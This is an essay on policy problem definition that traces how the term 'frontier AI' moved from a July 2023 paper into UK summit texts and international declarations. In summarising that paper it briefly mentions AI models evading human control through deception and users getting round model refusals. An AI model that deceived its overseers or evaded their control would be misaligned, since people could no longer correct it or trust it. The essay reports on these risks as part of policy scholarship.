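# Problem definition in AI policy: how terms such as "frontier AI" and "systemic risk" entered law, and whether they last

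## What policy scholars mean by problem definition

In public policy research, problem definition means deciding what is wrong with a situation, what causes it and what kind of remedy would fit. In *The powers of problem definition*, the political scientist Janet Weiss (1989) called the result a "package of ideas" made up of an account, at least implicit, of the causes and consequences of an undesirable circumstance and a theory of how to improve it. People who get their definition accepted influence later choices, because the definition affects which evidence seems relevant, which solutions look workable, who takes part and how people judge success.

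AI is a recent case of problem definition. Since 2023 governments have adopted terms that AI safety researchers helped to supply. These researchers study how advanced AI might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and legislators in US states have defined "catastrophic risk" by the number of casualties or the dollar value of damage. Politicians have since vetoed, repealed or renamed some of the measures that used these terms. This raises the questions of whether the terms outlived the measures and whether other people would have supplied much the same terms anyway.

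A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform many different kinds of task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Conditions and problems

People put up with many conditions they dislike without expecting a government to act. John Kingdon, the American political scientist whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* remains the main reference on this subject, held that conditions turn into problems when "we come to believe that we should do something about them". Knaggård (2013), in *Framing the Problem*, quotes the line and adds that a condition has no political meaning until someone tells a story about it. In an example from Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple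 streams analysis*, an unemployment rate of 10 percent draws little notice in a country where that is always the rate, but after a jump from 6 to 10 percent people notice and advocates compete to explain it.

People can define the same condition in several ways. Cairney and Zahariadis recall that, over five decades, people have understood tobacco as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal private choice, a public danger that calls for regulation, and part of an epidemic. Medical evidence mattered, but it could not by itself settle whether smokers, manufacturers or governments should change their conduct. Policy scholars call a lack of facts "uncertainty" and the existence of several possible interpretations "ambiguity". Research can reduce uncertainty, but usually only persuasion can reduce ambiguity. For example, an engineer can report exactly how much compute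 was used to train a model without settling whether the problem with the model is the jobs it displaces or the weapons it might help someone build.

Weiss separates problem definition from agenda setting, the process by which some problems gain public attention at a given time and place. A striking new definition may or may not help a problem get onto the agenda. Kingdon's framework is mainly about agendas, but much of it is also relevant to definitions.

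### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon studied US federal health and transport policy, conducted 240 interviews, and found that policymaking was less orderly than the textbook sequence, in which a policymaker spots a problem, officials draw up options, and the policymaker picks the best one. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision makers move around an organisation and meet partly by chance. In Kingdon's version, the multiple-streams framework, problems, policy proposals and politics develop separately until someone joins them.

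In the problem stream, officials learn of conditions through indicators, focusing events and feedback. Indicators are routine measurements, such as unemployment rates or carbon dioxide emissions. A focusing event is a sudden, vivid occurrence, such as a plane crash or an oil spill, that draws officials' attention. Feedback is what people learn from existing programmes, and they often interpret it differently. Critics can blame the disappointments of Lyndon Johnson's war on poverty on too little money or on government itself, and each explanation defines a different problem. Even a disaster may lose attention quickly, and Kingdon thought that crises hold it mainly when they reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds". *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises Thomas Birkland's later research, in which a focusing event's effect depends on how clear its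 causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

Meanwhile, specialists work on proposals in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup". Researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts and interest-group experts try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and rework the ones that meet resistance, a process Kingdon called softening. The proposals that survive are those that officials could implement at a tolerable cost, that fit the specialists' values, and that the public and elected politicians might accept. This takes far longer than the average burst of attention lasts, so advocates prepare solutions ahead of the problems they will attach them to. Cairney and Zahariadis infer that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. If that is right, a definition whose remedy officials can administer has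 an advantage over a more accurate one that leaves them with nothing to do.

The politics stream covers changes of government, shifts in the balance of power in the legislature, pressure from interest groups, and the "national mood". Kingdon used "mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians and other insiders perceive it, which can differ from poll results. A new administration may take up a proposal that its predecessor ignored for years, even though neither the problem nor the proposal has changed.

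Major change becomes likely when the streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and politicians are willing. Some windows open on a schedule, as with elections and annual budgets, and others follow a catastrophe. Policy entrepreneurs join the streams, a process called coupling. Kingdon described them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). He also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, since they cannot create the window themselves. They need persistence and access to powerful people.

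### Two windows and a new role

Explaining how proposals reach the agenda does not explain why so many of them never become law. In 2015 Nicole Herweg and colleagues therefore split the single window in two. As Signé explains their model, entrepreneurs join a problem to a policy in the agenda window to produce a proposal, then try to get it adopted in the decision window. Formal institutions, such as veto powers and the number of seats each party has, matter much more in the decision window. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that different people, skilled at building coalitions, then bargain over the content.

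The split helps trace what happens to a definition after a bill is defeated. A governor's veto closes the decision window on the bill. By then, however, legislators, their staff and the lobbyists on both sides may have spent a year discussing the problem in the bill's terms, and they can keep using those terms after the veto.

Åsa Knaggård saw a gap early in the process Kingdon describes, where problems seem to emerge from indicators, events and feedback without anyone in particular making them. She gave that work to a separate role, which she first called the knowledge broker and, in a 2015 article that Signé cites, the problem broker. A broker frames a condition as a political problem and implies that something should change, but does not promote a specific measure. An entrepreneur promotes the measure and ties it to the problem. The distinction concerns activities, so one person can do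 both. For example, a scientist might describe a danger and then lobby for a licensing scheme.

Knaggård's evidence comes from Swedish and international climate policy between 1975 and 2007. Some scientists in that period worked to have climate change accepted as a political problem and deliberately avoided linking it to particular policies. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to Sweden's Social Democratic government, was among the most influential. He and others regularly met civil servants and politicians through Swedish expert committees, and they succeeded because they had this access and were persistent and credible. This is a single case, and climate policy relies unusually heavily on science, so scientists may be less prominent in other fields. In school policy, Knaggård notes, teachers and parents play the same role. Her standard of success still applies in those fields.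 A framing has succeeded when people inside the political system take it as given, which can happen among junior civil servants well before any minister acts.

These roles may be hard to separate in AI policy. Signé reports that Khanal and colleagues (2025) argue that large technology companies act as problem brokers when they draw attention to some AI issues over others. In their account, the companies also act as policy entrepreneurs and lobbyists, so they depend less on waiting for a policy window.

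### Before, during and after a decision

Drawing on a study of US government paperwork, Weiss gave problem definition three roles in policymaking. First, it is an "overture" that sets the intellectual framework within which analysts look for options. Second, it is part of the policymaking process itself. Legislators can pass a law without agreeing on what problem it solves, so rival definitions may persist while officials draft rules and run programmes, and advocates use them to attack opponents and hold coalitions together. Third, once a few offices accept a definition, neighbouring offices come under pressure to adopt it.

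In the last and least familiar role Weiss describes, an accepted definition is itself an outcome of policymaking. It changes the language officials use and who gets blamed, and it puts some groups on the defensive while giving others a reason to organise. These effects can matter as much as the clauses of a statute. Weiss conceded that they are hard to measure, because the influence of ideas is difficult to separate from the political and institutional forces around them.

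Blame enters a definition through its account of causes. The political scientist Deborah Stone (2022), in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a reprint of an essay from 1989, called such accounts causal stories. They tell an audience who is responsible and whether anyone meant the harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists her four kinds:

- Accidental causes are matters of luck or nature, such as floods, for which nobody is at fault.
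- Intentional causes involve a person or group that knowingly did harm.
- Inadvertent causes are deliberate acts with results that nobody wanted, often through ignorance or carelessness.
- Mechanical causes work through an intermediary, such as a machine or a person under orders, that carries out someone else's will.

The choice of story largely determines the remedy. If a developer carelessly releases a dangerous model, the story is inadvertent, and a duty to test before release seems a natural remedy. If a terrorist uses the same model to plan an attack, the story is intentional, and attention turns to who should have access. An AI system that acts outside human direction is hard to classify because people disagree about whether to treat it as a faulty machine or as something closer to an agent.

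Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated-equilibrium theory tries to explain why policy in most fields barely moves for years and then changes suddenly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the theory as emphasising issue definition and agenda setting. A policy image is the prevailing way of understanding an issue, and it combines fact with emotional appeal. A settled group holds a policy monopoly when it controls both that image and access to the institutions that decide. The monopoly breaks down when new participants get in, or when challengers take the issue to another venue, such as from a legislature to a court, where people find a different image persuasive. Cairney and Jones (2016) point out in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that Baumgartner and Jones allowed for much faster change in venues with little commitment to the old policy, whereas Kingdon expected specialists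 to take a long time to accept new ideas.

A definition can therefore last because people have come to accept it or because a few institutions are protecting it. These two cases look much the same from inside the monopoly, so use of the definition by outsiders and former opponents is better evidence of acceptance than use by insiders.

### Loose use and weak tests

Kingdon's popularity is a poor guide to how much his framework explains. Cairney and Jones draw on a review of 1,933 publications that had cited it since 2000. Only 311 counted as meaningful applications, and nearly all of the other 1,622 mentioned Kingdon in passing. Cairney and Jones then read 41 studies, most of them chosen by a leading proponent to show the approach at its best, and found three that stated and tested hypotheses. They blame how easy the framework is to take up, since a researcher can read one book, or a couple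 of chapters, and produce a publishable case study. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis repeated the count for 2014 to 2022. They kept 334 of 3,459 articles, and required each abstract to state that the article applied the framework.

A more serious worry than careless use is that the framework may be impossible to disprove. An analyst can explain any policy change by saying that a window opened, and any lack of change by saying that it stayed shut. Paul Sabatier complained that windows turn up in after-the-fact explanations like a *deus ex machina*. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn more generally that confusing a metaphor with a model can hold back testable theory. The claim that the streams are independent illustrates the problem. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in violence prevention in Texas schools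 and found the same participants raising problems and proposing solutions. Knaggård answers that the separation was only ever analytical. That may be a fair reading of Kingdon, but it defends the framework by giving up one of the few claims that a survey could test.

Its defenders have replied with propositions that could turn out false. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five:

1. People are more likely to see an issue as a problem after a sudden change in an indicator they value or after a focusing event.
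2. Whether a proposal is available depends on its feasibility, its fit with the values of the policy network and its cost.
3. Politicians are more receptive to proposals they "own", that match the national mood and that face muted opposition from powerful groups.
4. Entrepreneurs succeed more often when they are persistent, well connected and good at building coalitions.
5. An issue rises when skilled entrepreneurs show, during an open window, that a solution already well received among specialists would solve it.

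Some research does test claims of this kind in ways that could refute them. Michael Howlett found in Canadian data that routine windows, such as those after elections, are far more common than random ones. Xufeng Zhu's work on China, by contrast, is hard to reconcile with the second proposition. He found that a proposal's technical infeasibility could help it, because the bureaucracy could not handle it routinely and higher authorities had to step in. The fifth proposition still relies on recognising an open window, and Cairney and Zahariadis admit that two of their five remain metaphorical.

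For AI policy, the framework is safer as a vocabulary for reconstructing events than as proof of why they happened. Anyone who says that a window opened in 2023 should be able to point to hearings, speeches and draft bills from that year, not only to the measures that followed. The five propositions also cover only agenda setting, and none predicts how long a definition will last once the window has closed.

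### Five parts and a test of survival

Dividing a definition into parts makes it easier to follow from one measure to the next. The working division used here has five parts and draws on Weiss and Stone, though neither sets it out in this form.

| Part | Question | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What do people call it? | "Frontier AI" |
| Boundary test | Which models or companies fall inside? | Training compute above a stated number of FLOP |
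| Harm | Which bad outcome matters? | Deaths or damage above a stated figure |
| Causal story | Who or what brings it about? | A developer releases a powerful model without adequate checks |
| Implied remedy | What should someone do? | Developers test their models and report the results |

The causal story comes from Stone. The harm and the remedy are in Weiss's "package of ideas". The boundary test generalises a rule for telling reasonable burdens from unreasonable ones, which Weiss identified in a 1942 US statute on government forms. The name has its own row because a label can stay the same while other parts of the definition change. A government could keep the words "frontier AI" and change the harm from accidents to foreign competition, or keep a compute threshold and use it to allocate subsidies instead of imposing safety duties.

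A policy win is the adoption of a particular measure, such as an order, a statute, an institute or a summit declaration. A definition outlasts a measure when later measures still use part of it after officials have vetoed, repealed or renamed the first one. The evidence that a definition has lasted is strongest when opponents of the original measure write the same boundary test or the same harm into their own. Borrowing by officials in another jurisdiction is also strong evidence, because they have no obligation to the people who wrote the original. When the original sponsors reintroduce their own text, it mostly shows that they have not given up. A clause that stays in law only because nobody bothered to repeal it is even weaker evidence.

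If later measures dropped part of a problem definition, that would be evidence that the part had not survived. So would officials adopting a rival definition with its own harm and culprit. If officials keep a word but apply it to different models for a different purpose, only the name has lasted. Politicians who mention a term only to reject it have not adopted it, even if they mention it often.

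A definition's survival also doesn't show where it came from. If officials with no link to the first authors were already drafting a similar threshold, it may have lasted because the technology made it an obvious choice for everyone. In that case, the first authors mostly affected its timing.

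## How "frontier AI" became a policy term

"Frontier AI" had no settled meaning before 2023. Writers had long used "frontier" as an adjective for work at the leading edge of research, and the Oxford English Dictionary's examples run from guided missiles in 1955 to a 2018 tweet about blockchain and machine learning. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the term's history, describes a database search that found the exact phrase in news reports from around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted new experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and in April CIO Magazine described deep learning as "frontier AI research". The earliest academic article the search found, from 2019, discussed AI in medicine. These writers used the phrase for new research, not for a class of dangerous models.

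### Who coined it

Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". This was two weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in which he was due to take part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which had a few OpenAI co-authors but was mostly by other people. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier instead date the use of the term for powerful foundation models to 2018, in their essay *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024).

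None of these accounts is quite right. The 2018 examples in the blog post concern fields of research, not models. People may have credited OpenAI because its web page *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) carried the July paper on the day it came out, but the phrase was already in use. A footnote in the July paper quotes an earlier definition from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues had published that May. They counted a model as frontier if it came close to or exceeded the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The July paper's contribution was to tie the phrase to severe danger and to a programme of regulation.

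### The July 2023 paper

The paper has 24 authors. Markus Anderljung, listed first, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Eight authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. A ninth had contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note in the paper, being listed did not mean endorsing every claim, either personally or for an employer.

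"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". It gives four examples of such capabilities: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" was deliberate, because its authors believed that no model then in use had reached this level but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might. They also admitted that the definition was too imprecise for use in regulation.

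Anderljung and colleagues argued that three difficulties set these models apart from other software:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared abruptly as models grew. Critics called this a mirage that comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The authors replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. Users can also raise a model's abilities after release, by giving it tools or just asking it to reason step by step.
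- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways round the refusals. Many abilities are harmful only in context. A model that writes advertising copy can write propaganda, and the developer may have no means of knowing which a customer wants.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on public websites within a week.

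If all three hold, rules for particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure, come too late, because a dangerous model may already have been copied or stolen. The paper therefore called for oversight to begin during development. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing (disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers), and ways to secure compliance. The compliance options ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that could impose penalties, to a government licence for deploying a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. The paper said licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

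Under the initial standards, developers would assess a model's risks before release, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide how to release the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. For the highest level of risk, the authors imagined an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture. They wrote that a developer should not deploy such a model and should consider deleting it. By describing a danger and promoting remedies in the same document, they acted as both problem brokers and policy entrepreneurs.

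### The definition in five parts

The word "frontier" suggests pioneering work to some readers and danger ahead to others, which Making Science Public compares to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The word also suggests that only the newest models are dangerous. Under the paper's definition, however, a model that could help someone build a weapon would still qualify after better models had overtaken it. Toner and Fist point out in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of workshops held in the summer of 2023, that a definition based on risk will in time cover models far behind the state of the art, which most people wouldn't call "frontier".

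The boundary test covers general models and leaves out narrow ones, however dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system fell outside the definition because it was narrow. The authors reasoned that people who build such tools intend the harm or can at least foresee it, and that more targeted laws would suit them better. The test also has a practical flaw, because an official must judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. For this reason, some of the co-authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of AI capability.

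The paper covers harms that involve significant physical injury or the disruption of key social functions on a global scale, which excludes biased hiring software and lost jobs. The paper also says that society should urgently address the risks of existing systems and that frontier regulation should be only one part of a wider policy, but these caveats are harder to quote than the definition.

The causal story combines Stone's inadvertent and intentional types, since the paper covers both accidents and misuse. In both cases, the developer makes the important decisions. Much less of the story concerns the employers and police forces that choose where to use AI, or the commercial rivalry that may rush a release.

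The implied remedy is therefore to test, report on and perhaps license the products of a few large companies. This gives people who can evaluate models a prominent role. There were other proposals at the time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares the paper with one that the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups published in August 2023. That proposal began with enforcing existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition.

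### The terms it competed with

Advocates had many other terms to choose from. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Four of these terms were serious alternatives to "frontier AI".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It was the best known of the four terms, but researchers disagreed about how to test for it and many listeners associated it with science fiction. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but a regulator may be able to apply that term only in retrospect. "Foundation model" described systems that already existed, but it covered many that nobody thought capable of catastrophe. "General-purpose AI" was similarly broad,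 and Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they avoided it because European legislators were already using it in drafts of the AI Act.

That footnote is the most direct evidence that the authors chose their words with legislation in mind. There is broader evidence in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. The post was meant to help people who talk to non-specialists, including those trying to improve government policy, and it judged terms by their connotations as well as their accuracy. "Superintelligence" sounded like science fiction and "transformative AI" like jargon. "Frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and the post cites John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. However,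 one person associated the word with American colonial expansion, and using it might make speakers seem sympathetic to industry.

The post appeared after the July paper, so it cannot explain why Anderljung and colleagues chose the term. But it shows that, within months, people in the same field were choosing words partly for their effect on officials. Their preferred labels differed. The post recommended the plainer "advanced AI" as the default and reserved "frontier AI" for the most capable models at a given moment, which is closer to Shevlane's meaning than to the July paper's.

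### From dangerous models to advanced ones

On 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the paper came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The Forum's definition of a frontier model compared models with one another and did not mention danger.

The British government used both kinds of definition within two months. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The September announcement described models with potentially dangerous capabilities, in nearly the same words as a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors. But *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, was last updated on 31 October and defined frontier AI by comparison with other models.

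| Date in 2023 | Source | What makes a model "frontier" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | It is close to or above the average of the most capable models, and different from others | Relative capability |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | It could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety | Dangerous capability |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | It exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models | Relative capability |
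| September | UK taskforce announcement | It could severely threaten public safety and global security | Dangerous capability |
| October | UK summit introduction | It performs many tasks and matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | Relative capability |

The government said only that it had built on definitions from civil society and companies. The Forum's definition is the closest of the earlier versions to the October text. The main difference is that the October text adds the word "match", so it covers the leading models already on the market as well as those that surpass them.

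The new wording let officials say which models they meant without first showing that any of them was dangerous. Danger was no longer part of the definition. The UK government described the harms separately and named misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control as its two priorities for the summit. The range of harms also narrowed. Persuasive disinformation had been one of the July paper's four examples of a dangerous capability, but the summit document listed misinformation, along with discrimination and mass automation, among the wider risks left to other international bodies and domestic policy.

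Under a relative test, a dangerous model drops out of the category once newer models overtake it, although people can still misuse it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law written this way could fail to cover harmful models that are no longer at the technical frontier. The summit document included some narrow AI in the summit's scope, which partly allowed for dangerous systems that were never general, but it did not call those systems frontier AI.

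Later writers have mostly kept the relative meaning. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a journal article that cites documents from the 2024 Seoul summit, uses the British definition. In November 2025, Narayanan and colleagues used the July paper as one of their case studies but defined frontier systems as "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". The name lasted, but the July paper's boundary test had begun to lose support within four months.

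### Objections to the term

Stilgoe complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The first charge has some merit. A third of the July paper's authors had company affiliations, although Narayanan and colleagues list the paper as the academic proposal. The October definition most resembles that of an industry body. Yet the July paper also said that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and it raised the possibility of licences that its authors' employers would have needed. *Paper launch*, an announcement from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where one of the lead authors worked, also called for independent government regulation.

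A sceptic could answer that large companies often do well under licensing, because they can afford it and new competitors cannot. The paper lists regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among its worries. The best reply to the suspicion that big companies wanted rules to hold back small ones is that a narrow scope spares small developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting all models trained with less compute than a very high threshold, which they estimated would cost about $100 million or more to reach, and Toner and Fist saw the same advantage in aiming only at the most expensive models. But a narrow scope does not answer Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda. Toner and Fist accept that algorithmic discrimination and job displacement do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so a policy limited to frontier AI would neglect them.

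In *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich (2024) argues that people should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the terminology does harm. Sanders and Schneier similarly object to the metaphor, writing that the idea of a frontier has provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation" in American history and could do the same for AI. In the Jacobin version of their essay (2024), they add that early internet activists also thought of cyberspace as a frontier, one of whom said that "this one has no end".

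The best reply is the practical point that a fixed term goes out of date as the technology advances, while a relative one does not. In the 1990s US officials had to revise a fixed export-control threshold for "high-performance computers" six times within a decade. That is a reason to keep a category that moves with the technology, but not a reason to call it "frontier". A government persuaded by Helfrich could call the same models "the most advanced general-purpose AI" and lose very little. Under either name, someone still has to work out which models are the most advanced at any given time, and in October 2023 the British government said it was still working on this.

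## How the frontier AI framing reached the international summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Governments had already published a great deal about AI, but US officials, at least, had written little about catastrophe. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 strategic documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had collected on its AI website. Schiff recorded the focusing events, indicators, problems, solutions and frames in each paragraph of the roughly 2,300 pages.

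Schiff called an event or indicator "traditional" if it concerned matters such as economic growth, military competition or technical progress, and "transformative" if it concerned social or ethical harm. Nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional, as were 84% of the indicators. Journalists had reported widely on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, but officials seldom mentioned them. Ethics in general came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation (59). Yet innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Officials often valued ethics as a way to win public trust and increase adoption of AI. The problem they raised most often was the need to realise AI's benefits.

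The 96% figure is weaker evidence about AI safety than it seems, because Schiff's coding scheme counted experts' concerns as traditional. Schiff's separate observation that warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present" is better evidence. One person did all the coding. The documents came mostly from executive agencies, so the study is a baseline for US officials rather than for legislators or the British government.

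### The three streams in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Both releases let politicians see for themselves what the technology could do, and so served as focusing events, although such events are usually disasters. People who worried about advanced AI used the attention to make two public appeals. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

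The statement is close to a pure case of what Knaggård calls problem brokering. It named a harm but proposed no measure, so a politician could agree with it without promising anything. The letter called for a specific measure, which no government adopted. A post on Inforrm, a blog about media law, observed that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, into action, despite his reputation for being friendly to technology.

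Specialists had already proposed solutions, including model evaluations (Shevlane and colleagues) and reporting duties and possible licences (Anderljung and colleagues). Testing was the easiest to adopt because a government could start with money, staff and the companies' cooperation, without a new law. Schiff suggests that US officials had found it easier to act on ethical concerns that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy. Testing looked like such a fix for catastrophic risk.

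TechCentral reported in September 2023 that Sunak was trying to put Britain at the forefront of AI. Other governments had already taken up much of the international work on AI policy. The G7 had begun its Hiroshima Process on AI in May, and the OECD had its own AI principles. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, British officials argued that these forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. A meeting on frontier safety with a wider guest list would not duplicate them. Nine of the countries at the summit, including China, Indonesia and Nigeria, belonged to none of the existing groups. The term "frontier AI" therefore helped Britain distinguish its summit from other forums, as well as describing a class of models.

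### The people who joined the streams

Two men from the technology industry helped Sunak join the streams. Ian Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times in April that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. In June Sunak made him chair of the government's AI taskforce, where Hogarth, until then a problem broker, could also promote a solution. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, advised Sunak on AI and was one of his two representatives in the preparations for the summit.

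*How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, a September 2023 Politico article by Laurie Clarke, pointed to the influence of technologists who feared a catastrophe. A month later, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that this network might draw attention away from other worries about AI and benefit the leading companies connected to it. In Britain, the taskforce's September progress report listed the Center for AI Safety as a partner organisation and Bengio as an adviser.

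Safety researchers had the kind of access that Knaggård found so important in Swedish climate policy, but it is less clear how much difference it made. Sunak had his own reasons for wanting a summit, and fellowships in Washington cannot explain Britain's decision to hold one. Researchers probably had more influence over the summit's subject than over that decision.

### Four summits and their texts

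Governments have since held three more summits in the series. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Name of event | "Frontier" | Severe harm | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Yes, with a definition | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Yes | "Severe risks" | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China |
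| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Yes, with a definition | Severe risks that a company would consider "intolerable" | 16 companies at first |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | No | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | No | No | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the US, the UK and China |

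The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI in nearly the same way as the British introduction to the summit. The signatories attributed harm to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wanted developers to test their models and be open about the results, and did not mention licences.

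The signatories also kept the older economic frame, recommending a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account. The G20 leaders had agreed to something close to this in New Delhi two months earlier. The signatories also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. A government could sign out of fear of a catastrophe or to get a share of the benefits.

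China's presence seems to have affected which harms the delegates discussed. Frank noted that they discussed cyberattacks only by non-state actors, whereas many people in Washington concerned with AI and cybersecurity worried mainly about China. On the second day a smaller group met without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it included the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that Sunak's claimed results included a deal to vet models before release and a panel of experts. The International AI Safety Report originated with that panel.

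Many people objected to the choice of subject. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy in London, asked whether an elderly man's loss of health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". Most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead. Frank reported that many of them saw the narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. He also found that the delegates warned of catastrophe from later models but were fairly calm about existing systems, which they considered "relatively easily controlled".

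### Seoul

Six months later the South Korean and British governments left "safety" out of the name of the second summit. The UK government's programme for the event, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), subtitled the leaders' session "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals.

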